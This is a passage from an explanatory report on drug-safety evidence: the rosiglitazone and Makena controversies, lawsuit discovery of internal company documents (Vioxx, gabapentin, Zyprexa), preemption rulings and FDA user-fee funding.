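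Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial. ADOPT had 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 2,895 on two other drugs. If rosiglitazone made no difference, its group should have had about 22.8 of the trial's 68 heart attacks. It had 27, an excess of 4.2. The method adds up the excesses from all the trials and divides the total by a measure of how much it would vary by chance. The result is the logarithm of the *odds ratio*, and for a rare event the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk.

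*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reported an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, which means about 43% more heart attacks. The range compatible with the data was 1.03 to 1.98, according to *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007). For death from heart disease and related causes, the ratio was 1.64, with a range of 0.98 to 2.74. Only about 0.6% of the patients had a heart attack, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra heart attack for every 400 people treated during the trials.

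### The statistical objections

The analysis was based on few events. By a rough calculation, if three of the 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone had been misdiagnosed, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. Most of the trials were designed to measure blood sugar, and no single committee had checked the heart attack diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski also had only summaries of the trials, so they could not see when each heart attack happened.

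Critics also objected that the method ignores trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Ignoring them makes sense for estimating a ratio, since such a trial is compatible with the drug doubling the risk or halving it. But a reader who wants to know how many patients the drug harms should count those trials, because they suggest that the number is small. Later in 2007, George Diamond and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods that included them. Their estimated ratios for heart attacks ranged from 1.26 to 1.43, and some were not statistically significant.

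The trials also differed in their patients, doses and comparison drugs, and the method assumes that rosiglitazone multiplies the risk by the same amount in all of them.

These objections weaken the claim that Nissen and Wolski proved harm, but they give little reason to think the drug was safe, since the alternative estimates were also above 1. The pooled result justified a warning and a proper trial.

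| Analysis | Heart attack risk relative to other treatments (range compatible with the data) |
|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Diamond and colleagues, 2007, lowest estimate | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.72) |
| RECORD, a single trial, 2009 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010, 56 trials including RECORD | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |

### From restriction to reprieve

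FDA first said the risk remained unclear, though its commissioner promised stronger warnings (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2007). At the end of July its advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. FDA put a boxed warning on the label that November. It also required GSK to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, a similar drug.

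European regulators had asked for a long trial when they approved the drug in 2000. That trial, RECORD, published in 2009, followed 4,447 patients for more than five years and found no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart and circulatory disease, although heart failure was twice as common among patients on rosiglitazone. But the patients and their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and the doctors decided which events to send to the committee that judged them. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer who read some of the patients' records, reported that heart problems had gone uncounted, mostly among patients on rosiglitazone.

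In June 2010, *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (Nissen and Wolski, 2010) updated the pair's earlier analysis and again found more heart attacks with the drug, but no increase in deaths from heart disease. The same day, FDA's David Graham and colleagues published a study of 227,571 Medicare patients who had started either rosiglitazone or a similar drug, pioglitazone. Those on rosiglitazone had about as many heart attacks, but more strokes, more heart failure and 14% more deaths. FDA's advisers split that July, with 12 of the 33 voting to withdraw rosiglitazone and ten to restrict it.

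In September 2010 FDA limited new prescriptions to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, including pioglitazone. Europe suspended all sales. FDA also stopped the head-to-head trial that could have answered the question, since it was hard to justify assigning patients to a drug the agency had just restricted.

FDA instead had GSK pay for a second review of RECORD. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which later re-judged outcomes in the avacopan trial, judged the deaths, heart attacks and strokes again without knowing who had taken which drug. The results hardly changed. In November 2013 FDA lifted most of the restrictions, and two years later it ended the programme.

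Duke's work rebutted the charge that RECORD's committee had been biased, but it could not fully rule out that doctors had failed to record events in the first place. RECORD's results were consistent with anything from 20% fewer heart attacks to 63% more, a range that includes the 43% increase Nissen and Wolski had estimated. FDA reasonably lifted the restrictions because the evidence of harm was weak, but the drug had not been shown to be safe for the heart. Few doctors went back to it when they could prescribe something else.

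The dispute had more effect on other drugs. From December 2008, FDA asked the makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval, and a 30% increase afterwards. In several of the large trials that followed, the new drugs prevented heart attacks or deaths.

### Makena

The question with rosiglitazone was whether it did harm, but the problem with Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate) was that its required trial found no benefit. FDA had approved Makena, a drug against premature birth, after three rounds of review.

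The evidence for hydroxyprogesterone caproate was one trial, in women who had already had a premature baby. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. But they had expected only about 37% of untreated women to deliver early, so the rate in the drug group was about what they had expected without treatment, and the rate in the placebo group was unusually high. The women on placebo had also had more previous premature births than those on the drug.

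The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in 2011 based on evidence that it prolonged pregnancy, which the agency thought likely to predict healthier babies. The company had to confirm the benefit to babies in a second trial, nearly four times as large as the first. In that trial, reported in 2019, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

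The second trial had taken nine years to enrol its patients. Many American doctors already prescribed the drug and few of their patients would risk being given a placebo, so most of the women came from other countries. The company, by then Covis Pharma, argued that these women were at lower risk. According to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, the agency tested this explanation and found that differences between the women did not account for the results. The drug failed in low-, medium- and high-risk groups.

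FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug's approval in 2020. Covis wanted the agency to narrow the drug's use and wait for another study (Reuters' *US FDA withdraws approval for Covis Pharma's preterm birth prevention drug* (2023)). Covis was entitled to a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and FDA announced the final withdrawal in April 2023. Doctors had continued to prescribe the drug for four years after the follow-up trial failed to confirm that it worked.

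Congress had passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022 to shorten such cases. The act lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while patients are still willing to join. It also gives FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug and makes companies report on these trials about every six months. A company can still contest a withdrawal, but the procedure no longer requires the kind of hearing that Covis had.

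### Two accounts of the required studies

Makena's makers finished their trial, but two accounts published in 2026 give very different impressions of how often other companies do. In July, RAPS described an article in *JAMA Network Open* which found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that FDA had approved with such obligations, and had made most of the results public. In September, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that FDA's records listed hundreds of studies as delayed, some by more than a decade.

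Both accounts can be true, mainly because one is based on following drugs from approval and the other on a list of unfinished studies. FDA removes a study from its public database a year after closing it, while an unfinished study stays there however late it is. Suppose that every year FDA orders 300 studies due in five years, and companies finish 270 of them on time and the other 30 ten years late. Nine in ten studies are then on time, but at any moment 300 of the 1,800 open studies, or one in six, are overdue, some by almost ten years.

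The accounts also differ in whether they report shares of drugs or of studies. A drug may have several studies attached to it, so the two shares may differ. A study also counts as complete even if the company finished it six years late.

FDA can *release* a company from a study that is no longer feasible or useful, so some studies are closed without being finished. Of the 1,553 studies that companies still owed the drug centre when the 2007 law passed, FDA had closed 98% by the end of 2024, including 406 from which it released the company. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* notes that the agency's earlier reports used "completed" for both finished and released studies.

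FDA reported that 1,147 of the 1,636 required studies open in September 2024, or 70%, were on schedule. This overstates progress because it includes unstarted studies whose start dates have not passed. However, FDA also counts a study as delayed if it missed its original dates, even if the company had a good reason. FDA's records of individual studies can also be wrong. Reuters' *Many drug companies fail to conduct timely safety checks on medicines* described a thyroid cancer registry that FDA's website listed as delayed in 2017, although the company had been enrolling patients since 2012.

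Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reports that of the 316 studies FDA ordered in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) by September 2024, and 75 (24%) were behind schedule. Companies seem to finish most required studies eventually, but a substantial minority run late. The delays matter more to patients than eventual completion, because patients take the drug before the results are known.

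FDA can fine a company that misses a deadline without good cause, up to $10 million in one proceeding. Reuters cited the example of Novartis, which FDA had told to test a lower dose of its multiple sclerosis drug Gilenya. The trial was still unfinished more than six years after approval, and the company blamed slow recruitment. Novartis had reported $2.8 billion in sales of the drug.

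## Using lawsuits to bring out internal documents

FDA can order a company to study a suspected harm, but it seldom learns what the company's staff have said to one another about it, which patients can find out by suing. Lawyers rather than regulators uncovered the Merck memorandum on the missing heart attacks in VIGOR and the second judgement of patients in the avacopan trial.

### From the complaint to the settlement

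A suit begins with a *complaint*, in which a patient typically claims that a drug injured her and that the company failed to warn her doctor. Insurers and shareholders can sue too, usually claiming that the company misled them. A judge can dismiss an implausible complaint before the company hands over any documents, so the lawyers must already have some evidence, such as a published study or an FDA warning. If thousands of patients sue over the same drug, the federal courts usually send their cases to one judge for the stages before trial, and the lawyers share the cost.

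Discovery then begins with document requests. The patients' lawyers list the kinds of records they want, such as every email about the drug's effect on the heart, and the company has to search for them. It can withhold confidential correspondence with its own lawyers, but it has to list what it withheld, and the other side can ask the judge to order the company to hand it over. The lawyers can also send a *subpoena*, a legal demand for records, to people outside the suit, such as a contractor that ran a trial.

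Next, the lawyers question the company's employees under oath in sessions called *depositions*. They can show an old email to the person who wrote it and ask what it meant. Each side also hires experts, who may receive the clinical trial data and must explain their conclusions in a written report. The judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, which often decides the case.

Early in a lawsuit, the judge usually signs a *protective order*, which lets the company mark documents as confidential and forbids anyone who receives them to use them outside the suit. The public generally sees a document only if a lawyer files it with the court or shows it at trial, and the judge can seal some of those too. Most suits end in a settlement, in which the company pays without admitting fault and no court decides whether the drug did harm.

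Discovery in a lawsuit covers records that regulators rarely see. US law does not let FDA inspectors demand a company's financial records, prices or most sales data. The agency's reviewers seldom have reason to ask for emails, marketing plans or analyses that the company ran and then set aside.

### Deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials

Merck hoped that its anti-inflammatory painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) would slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. It tested the drug against a placebo in 692 people who already had the disease (Study 091) and in 1,457 older people with mild memory problems (Study 078). The drug did not help in either trial, and in Study 078 more people developed Alzheimer's on rofecoxib than on placebo.

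Richard Kronmal, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, read Merck's files and reanalysed its data as an expert for people suing the company. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares what Merck published, what it told FDA and what its own statisticians calculated.

The published articles gave numbers of deaths but no statistical tests. The article on Study 091 reported nine deaths on rofecoxib and two on placebo, and called them "non-drug related". The article on Study 078 reported 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo during or just after treatment, and another 17 and 5 among people who had stopped taking their pills. Both articles concluded that patients tolerated the drug well.

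A Merck statistician had already tested the difference in a memorandum of April 8, 2001, using an intention-to-treat analysis. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a different count.

| Deaths | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Risk relative to placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001, internal: Study 091 | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 | 4.43 |
| April 2001, internal: Study 078 | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 | 2.55 |
| April 2001, internal: both | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 |
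| July 2001, sent to FDA: Study 091 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 | 1.75 |
| July 2001, sent to FDA: Study 078 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 | 1.69 |
| July 2001, sent to FDA: both | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.72 |

The statistician adjusted the April figures for age and sex, while the July ratios are simple divisions. Both versions include 46 deaths but group them differently. For Study 091, the July report added deaths from the three months after the trial ended, which raised the placebo deaths from three to eight. For Study 078, it left out people who had died more than 14 days after their last pill, which lowered the rofecoxib deaths from 21 to 15. Merck used a different rule for each trial, and both rules narrowed the gap between rofecoxib and placebo deaths.

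Leaving out deaths after treatment is sometimes reasonable, because if a drug does harm only while people take it, later deaths dilute the comparison. But a drug can also do lasting damage, or make people ill enough to stop taking it before they die. Psaty and Kronmal therefore argue that companies should always run the intention-to-treat analysis of harms, even if the protocol specifies a different analysis.

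FDA's reviewers noticed the excess anyway. Study 078 was still running in December 2001, when they asked Merck whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about it. Merck answered that the trial had no safety board, that it had not told the ethics committees, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet slides that Merck had circulated for a meeting on November 6 gave the risk of death across three Alzheimer's trials as 2.56 times the placebo rate, with a p-value of 0.001. FDA did not receive the intention-to-treat data until 2003. Study 078 ran for about two more years, during which another 20 people on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died.

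Merck replied in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen that much of the gap came from causes such as car accidents, electrocutions and infections, and that no other Vioxx trial had shown more deaths overall. While people were taking their pills, heart problems were equally common in both groups. Merck also said it had told FDA in July 2001 that it was still collecting data on people who had stopped taking them, and would send that data with the final reports.

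Merck's point about disclosure has some merit, because FDA could see that more people had died on the drug. The explanation about accidents is weaker, because 21 people on rofecoxib and six on placebo died of heart disease in Kronmal's count of the complete data. Merck's comparison of heart problems also left out those that came after people had stopped treatment. Whatever the company believed about the cause, it is hard to defend telling FDA that the deaths looked like chance only weeks after its own slides had put the odds of such a result from a drug with no effect at about one in a thousand.

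### Who wrote the articles

The same issue of *JAMA* carried a second study of Merck's files, *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, by Joseph Ross and three colleagues. It described how Merck staff and hired writing companies drafted articles, then recruited academics to put their names on them. Of 72 review articles, 50 had a single academic author, and only half disclosed the financial relationship with Merck, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

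The arrangement could affect what an article reported. The published article on ADVANTAGE, another Vioxx trial, left out some participants' deaths. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial", and then sent him a draft to edit, as *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts. Lisse said he had used the heart data that Merck gave him. Morten and Kapczynski cite research on ADVANTAGE as evidence of "seeding trials", which companies run mainly to market a drug to doctors.

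Merck replied that the outside authors had been "intimately involved" in the studies, and complained that the journal had not let it respond before publication. Five of the six people who wrote the two *JAMA* articles had been paid consultants for people suing Merck, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Merck’s use of ghostwriters criticized*.

A writer for The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists, made a more specific criticism after searching the same collection of documents. He confirmed some of the ghostwriting, but he also looked up several rheumatologists whose articles Ross's team had listed. The only document naming one of them was a decade-old grant request to a different company. The request cited an article by that person and had nothing to do with Vioxx. He found no documents naming another of the rheumatologists.

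These errors do not invalidate the evidence about articles whose drafts and correspondence survive, but they matter to the people named. They also show a danger of working from documents collected for a lawsuit. Such collections contain stray papers, and a person's name in one can look like evidence of involvement.

### Gabapentin

In 1993 FDA approved gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, as an add-on treatment for certain epileptic seizures. Doctors came to prescribe it widely for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that FDA has not approved, but a company may not promote it for those uses. In 2004 the Pfizer subsidiary Warner-Lambert paid $430 million to settle charges that it had promoted Neurontin for unapproved uses.

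Patients and insurers, including Kaiser, a large American health plan, then sued Pfizer for fraud. Kay Dickersin, an expert on publication bias at Johns Hopkins University, worked for the plaintiffs' lawyers and received Pfizer's protocols and internal reports. In 2009 she, Swaroop Vedula and two colleagues compared these documents with the published articles, as others had done with registry entries. According to the digest NEJM Clinician, they had documents on 21 trials, 12 of which had been published. In eight of those 12, the published primary outcome differed from the planned one.

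The protocols for the published trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles left out six of these and presented four as secondary. The articles listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of which were new. Of the eight published trials that reported a significant benefit, five had changed the primary outcome. For most of the trials, nobody could have found this from a registry, because the trials were too old to have registered their outcomes.

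The documents also revealed problems in the basic counts, which journal reviewers take on trust. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found that the company's report on one bipolar trial listed 42 randomised patients, while the article listed 25. They could not find a reason for the difference. Across the protocols, plans and articles, they found six definitions of "intention-to-treat", none of which matched the accepted one. Most excluded patients who had not taken a minimum amount of the drug or had not come back to be measured.

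Emails and memoranda can show a company's motives, which trial protocols cannot. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, used messages that became public in 2008 to trace the company's plans for publishing on the four unapproved uses. In one message, an employee suggested limiting the damage from a disappointing trial in nerve pain by delaying its publication for as long as possible.

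Pfizer called the suggestion that it had tried to mislead doctors "untrue" and pointed out that the 2009 study grew out of a report written for the lawsuit (ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*). Dickersin was unpaid, but the lawyers paid Vedula for research assistance, as both disclosed in *Practical guidance for using multiple data sources in systematic reviews and meta‐analyses*. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso, who had run one of the trials, also responded to the study in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (2010).

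The researchers' ties are a reason to check their work, but a comparison of two documents is easy to check if both are public. A jury also heard Pfizer's side and found for Kaiser in 2010. The judge tripled the damages to about $142 million, as racketeering law requires.

### The Zyprexa leak

Eli Lilly sold olanzapine as Zyprexa, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Thousands of patients sued, saying the drug had given them diabetes, and Lilly handed over its files under a protective order. In 2005 Lilly agreed to pay about $700 million to some 8,000 of these patients. The files stayed confidential, so people still taking the drug did not learn what was in them.

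In December 2006 David Egilman, an expert for the patients and later one of Ross's co-authors, sent hundreds of the documents to James Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer. Gottstein had subpoenaed them in an unrelated case about forced treatment, and Egilman complied before Lilly's lawyers could object. Gottstein gave copies to the *New York Times* and others. The newspaper reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar, and had encouraged its use in older people with dementia, a use FDA had not approved. Lilly said that the selected documents gave a misleading picture and denied promoting unapproved uses.

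The judge, Jack Weinstein, ruled in February 2007 that the men had deliberately evaded his order and told them to return the papers, but copies were already online. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000. In 2009 Lilly pleaded guilty to promoting Zyprexa for dementia in older people and paid about $1.4 billion to settle criminal and civil claims.

Weinstein had a good reason to enforce his confidentiality order. Companies hand over millions of pages without contesting each one partly because they trust the court to keep them private. But the order also kept evidence of a common side effect from doctors who were prescribing the drug. A judge could meet both concerns by exempting research on harms from the order at the start, while still protecting the company's factory methods and prices.

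### How much lawsuits add

Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn argued in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007) that trials and regulators often miss serious harms in widely used drugs, leaving patients' lawyers to investigate them. They wrote that lawsuits had produced new data on harms, prompted better analysis of old data and changed how companies and regulators behaved.

The court papers on Vioxx and gabapentin support much of this, but such papers usually explain a harm that others have already noticed. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because a trial found more heart attacks and strokes, not because of a lawsuit. Morten and Kapczynski overstate the case when they write that outside experts learned of the drug's heart risks only through litigation. In 2001, FDA had already posted a review with all 20 of VIGOR's heart attacks. The April 2001 memorandum on the Alzheimer's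 trials became widely known in 2008, too late to protect anyone from the drug, though it could still inform doctors about how companies count deaths.

Lawsuits bring out documents late, because patients cannot sue until they have been hurt. They also involve few drugs. Morten and Kapczynski call discovery a "small but vital" source of data, since most drugs never lead to a lawsuit, and when one does, protective orders keep much of the evidence secret. A lawsuit over a drug for a rare disease with a few hundred patients may not earn back the lawyers' costs, however serious the harm.

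A settlement can end an inquiry just as the evidence is ready. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to Vioxx plaintiffs (ABA Journal's *Merck Ghostwriters Behind Favorable Vioxx Articles*) after winning most of the cases that had reached a jury. The agreement did not resolve whether the company had misled FDA. But a settlement can also require disclosure if the party suing insists on it. New York State's settlement made GSK post its trial results, which Nissen and Wolski used to analyse rosiglitazone.

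Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that help them win, and a worried email from one employee may not represent what the company knew. Merck's lawyers had the rest of the files and a strong reason to produce any reassuring ones, so if they produced none, that is some evidence that none existed. The evidence is weaker after a settlement, because neither side has to finish its case.

Lawsuits can also spread fear of a harmless drug. Merrell Dow sold Bendectin for morning sickness, and parents of children with birth defects sued. In 1983 the company withdrew the drug because of the cost of the suits, although studies had not found that it caused defects. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

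In 1993, in one of the Bendectin suits, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are scientifically sound. Judges apply this test unevenly, so a large settlement is poor evidence that a drug is dangerous. In 2022 a federal judge rejected the plaintiffs' experts who said that the heartburn drug Zantac caused cancer, and dismissed thousands of claims. A Delaware judge then admitted similar experts in about 75,000 cases, and GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle most of the suits against it in state courts. In July 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the judge had been too lenient.

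### When FDA's approval blocks a suit

Patients' claims usually rest on state law, and federal law overrides state law if the two conflict. Companies therefore argue that FDA's approval of a drug and its label should bar the suit. This argument is called *preemption*, and if companies win it early enough, there is no discovery.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman* (2001) that patients could not sue a consultant for allegedly lying to FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Court reasoned that policing such lies is FDA's job, and that companies that feared these suits might overwhelm the agency with documents. A patient therefore can't sue merely because a company kept an analysis from FDA. She has to claim that the company breached a duty to her, usually by giving her doctor too weak a warning.

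*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) allowed that kind of claim against the makers of brand-name drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not change an FDA-approved label. But FDA's rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so the Court held that the company remained responsible for its label. The suit would have failed only if there were "clear evidence" that FDA would have refused the change.

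Makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies sold after a patent expires, cannot use that rule, because their labels must match the brand-name drug's. The Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients could not sue them for failing to add a warning. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it threw out a $21 million award to a woman who had lost most of her skin after taking a generic painkiller. She had argued that the drug's design was unsafe. The company could not change the ingredients either, and the Court held that state law could not require it to stop selling the drug.

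These rulings affect many patients, since about nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics. If two patients suffer the same injury from the same drug, only the one who was given the brand-name version may be able to sue. In 2013 FDA proposed letting generic makers update their warnings, which would have made such suits possible again, but it dropped the proposal in 2018. A few states, including California, let patients sue the brand-name company over the label that the generic had to copy.

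*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) defined the "clear evidence" that a brand-name company needs. The company must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA then told the company it would not approve one. Judges, not juries, decide whether it has done so. The test gives a company a reason to be frank with FDA, because an incomplete account forfeits the defence. The case concerned thigh fractures in people taking Merck's bone drug Fosamax. FDA had rejected a warning that Merck proposed in 2008, but the patients said Merck had worded it badly by writing about minor "stress fractures". In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the rejection did not bar their suits.

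### The public archives

Documents that become public in a lawsuit are of little use if they stay in a courthouse. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), runs the Drug Industry Document Archive, which grew out of the gabapentin litigation. One of the archive's founders disclosed in *Suicide-related behaviors in older patients with new anti-epileptic drug use* that the plaintiff's lead lawyer in one of those cases provided its first funding.

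UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run a newer archive of papers from the lawsuits over opioid painkillers. It contained 5,402,199 documents in September 2025, according to *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions*. They include emails, marketing budgets, business plans and trial transcripts, as *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* describes. Some settlements have added to the archive. For instance, when the consulting firm McKinsey settled with US states in 2021, it agreed to make its opioid papers public.

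Researchers have used little of this material so far. Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, found only 37 peer-reviewed papers based on drug companies' internal documents. Nearly all of the documents came from legal proceedings and concerned a handful of products. Ghostwriting was a topic in 19 of the papers, and undisclosed or selectively reported results in 16.

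Gagnon and Dong conclude that such scandals are symptoms of normal business practice. All 37 papers in their review found companies using hidden strategies, but the review included only papers that investigated such strategies at companies that had already been sued. It therefore shows which methods companies have used, but not how many companies use them. Measuring that would require internal files from randomly chosen companies, which no court has reason to order.

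## Who pays the regulator, and what difference it makes

Most of the checks described so far depend on FDA's reviewers, statisticians and inspectors, and drug companies pay for much of that work through *user fees*. The law makes a company pay when it applies to sell a drug, and again every year the drug stays on sale. Critics think an agency can't judge companies fairly while depending on their money. Defenders answer that without the fees FDA would have far fewer people to do the checks.

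### What the fees buy

By the late 1980s, drug companies and people with AIDS were both complaining that FDA took too long to decide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the fees, says in its *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992 and that 70% of new medicines reached patients in other countries first. FDA said it needed more reviewers, but Congress did not want to pay for them. Companies had resisted fees for years, partly because they expected Congress to take the money and cut FDA's budget by the same amount. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 because it said the fees would add to taxpayer funding and FDA promised to meet deadlines in return.

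RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the rates for the year that began on October 1, 2026. A company pays $4,600,753 for an application that contains clinical data and half that for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and so is a small company's first application.

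FDA keeps the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. An approval adds a product that pays the yearly fee, but it doesn't raise FDA's total fee revenue, because the law fixes the total before FDA divides it among the payers. About a fifth comes from applications and the rest from the yearly fees. So the simplest version of the accusation, that FDA approves drugs to collect more fees, is wrong. Because a fixed total is divided among the payers, the rates could fall this year, by 1.7% for applications and 5.7% for products, although the base revenue rose by almost 6%. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests two possible causes, either FDA's staff cuts or a recovery in the number of paying applications.

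In return, FDA promises to meet its ten-month and six-month deadlines at least 90% of the time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the clock starts only after the 60-day check for completeness, so the company waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency decided 38 of the 40 priority applications of this kind from the 2024 fiscal year on time, and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

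FDA's promise to companies that pay the fee covers only the date of its decision. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes". FDA approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review. The other companies had to try again, wait or give up.

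Nearly all of FDA's other promises also concern time, such as answering a company's request for an urgent meeting within 14 days. FDA notes in its report that these promises do not capture its continuing work on the safety of drugs already on sale. An official who wants to show Congress that the programme is succeeding can therefore cite how many decisions were made on time, but has no comparable figure for how many were correct.

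### The five-year bargain

The fees expire every five years, and the current law runs out on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, FDA negotiates with the companies' trade associations, mainly the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO). They agree on a *commitment letter*, which lists FDA's deadlines and its other promises about meetings, staffing and new programmes. Congress then passes a law that sets the fees.

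Congress could change the user-fee agreement, but if it doesn't pass a renewal in time, FDA loses the money that pays its reviewers. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) says that everyone involved treats the bill as "must pass". That makes it easy to attach other reforms to the bill, but hard to debate whether companies should fund the agency at all. O'Leary (2013) found that in 2012 Congress passed the renewal quickly and almost unanimously, without addressing the difficult questions about the programme's size and structure.

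If companies gain influence by paying, they most likely gain it in this negotiation. No company can buy an approval there, but the industry can help decide which parts of the FDA's work get deadlines and money.

### How large a share

People who argue about the fees often quote different percentages, most of which are correct. The figures in the table come from the White House's fiscal 2027 budget request, as Mondaq's *Ambitious Priorities* reports it.

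| Fees counted | Budget compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All FDA fees, $3.9 billion | Whole agency, $7.2 billion | 54% |
| Fees for human drugs, $1.91 billion | Human drugs programme, $2.54 billion | 75% |
| Fees for human drugs, $1.91 billion | Whole agency, $7.2 billion | 27% |

The first row covers the whole agency, which also inspects food and collects fees from the makers of medical devices and tobacco. The second row is the relevant one for judging who pays for drug reviews, although it includes the fees that generic companies pay under a separate law. Mixing the rows leads to mistakes. In a 2021 book, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote that FDA received 45% of its budget "from the pharmaceutical industry", according to Roll Call's *Targeting FDA user fees would leave agency gutted, experts say* (2025). That was roughly the share from all fees, so it overstated drug companies' share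 of the whole agency's budget and understated their share of the budget for drug regulation.

The companies' share is still growing. The same request would cut taxpayers' money for the drugs programme by $53 million and raise fees by $92 million, taking the companies' share from about 73% to 75%. The 1992 rule that fees must add to public money does not prevent this, because it sets a minimum that Congress has to keep paying, and the fees have grown much faster than that minimum.

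### Europe and Britain

European regulators rely on fees even more. In a 2022 article in the *BMJ*, the journalist Maryanne Demasi asked regulators what share of their budgets came from the companies they regulate. The share was 89% for EMA and 86% for Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), compared with 65% for FDA's drug work then.

Unlike the FDA, EMA and the MHRA do not have to agree on a new list of promises with the industry every five years to keep their fee income. EU legislation sets EMA's fees, and EMA passes part of them to the national agencies whose experts assess the drugs. The British government sets the MHRA's fees to cover its costs. Companies still lobby over the amounts.

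The EMA also has a deadline, 210 days for its scientific assessment, but the clock stops while the company answers questions. An assessor who still has concerns can therefore gain time by sending the company a question. An FDA reviewer can extend the deadline by three months if the company submits a lot of new material, but otherwise has to decide by then or miss it.

Fees don't guarantee fast reviews. After Brexit, the MHRA lost the money it had earned by assessing drugs for the EMA, cut its staff and built up a long backlog.

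### Faster reviews

Reviews got much faster. The Chamber of Commerce says the median approval time is now 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones, and that about 70% of new medicines now reach Americans first. Some of the speedup would have happened anyway, since approval times were already falling before 1992, but the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues concluded in 2005 that the fees accounted for most of it.

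In a 2008 cost-benefit study, Tomas Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also calculated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons could have caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

The gain looks large enough that a good deal of error wouldn't erase it, but the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a serious new warning. We also can't tell from the study whether it mattered who paid, because patients would have had the same drugs just as early if Congress had hired the same reviewers with tax money.

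### What happens near a deadline

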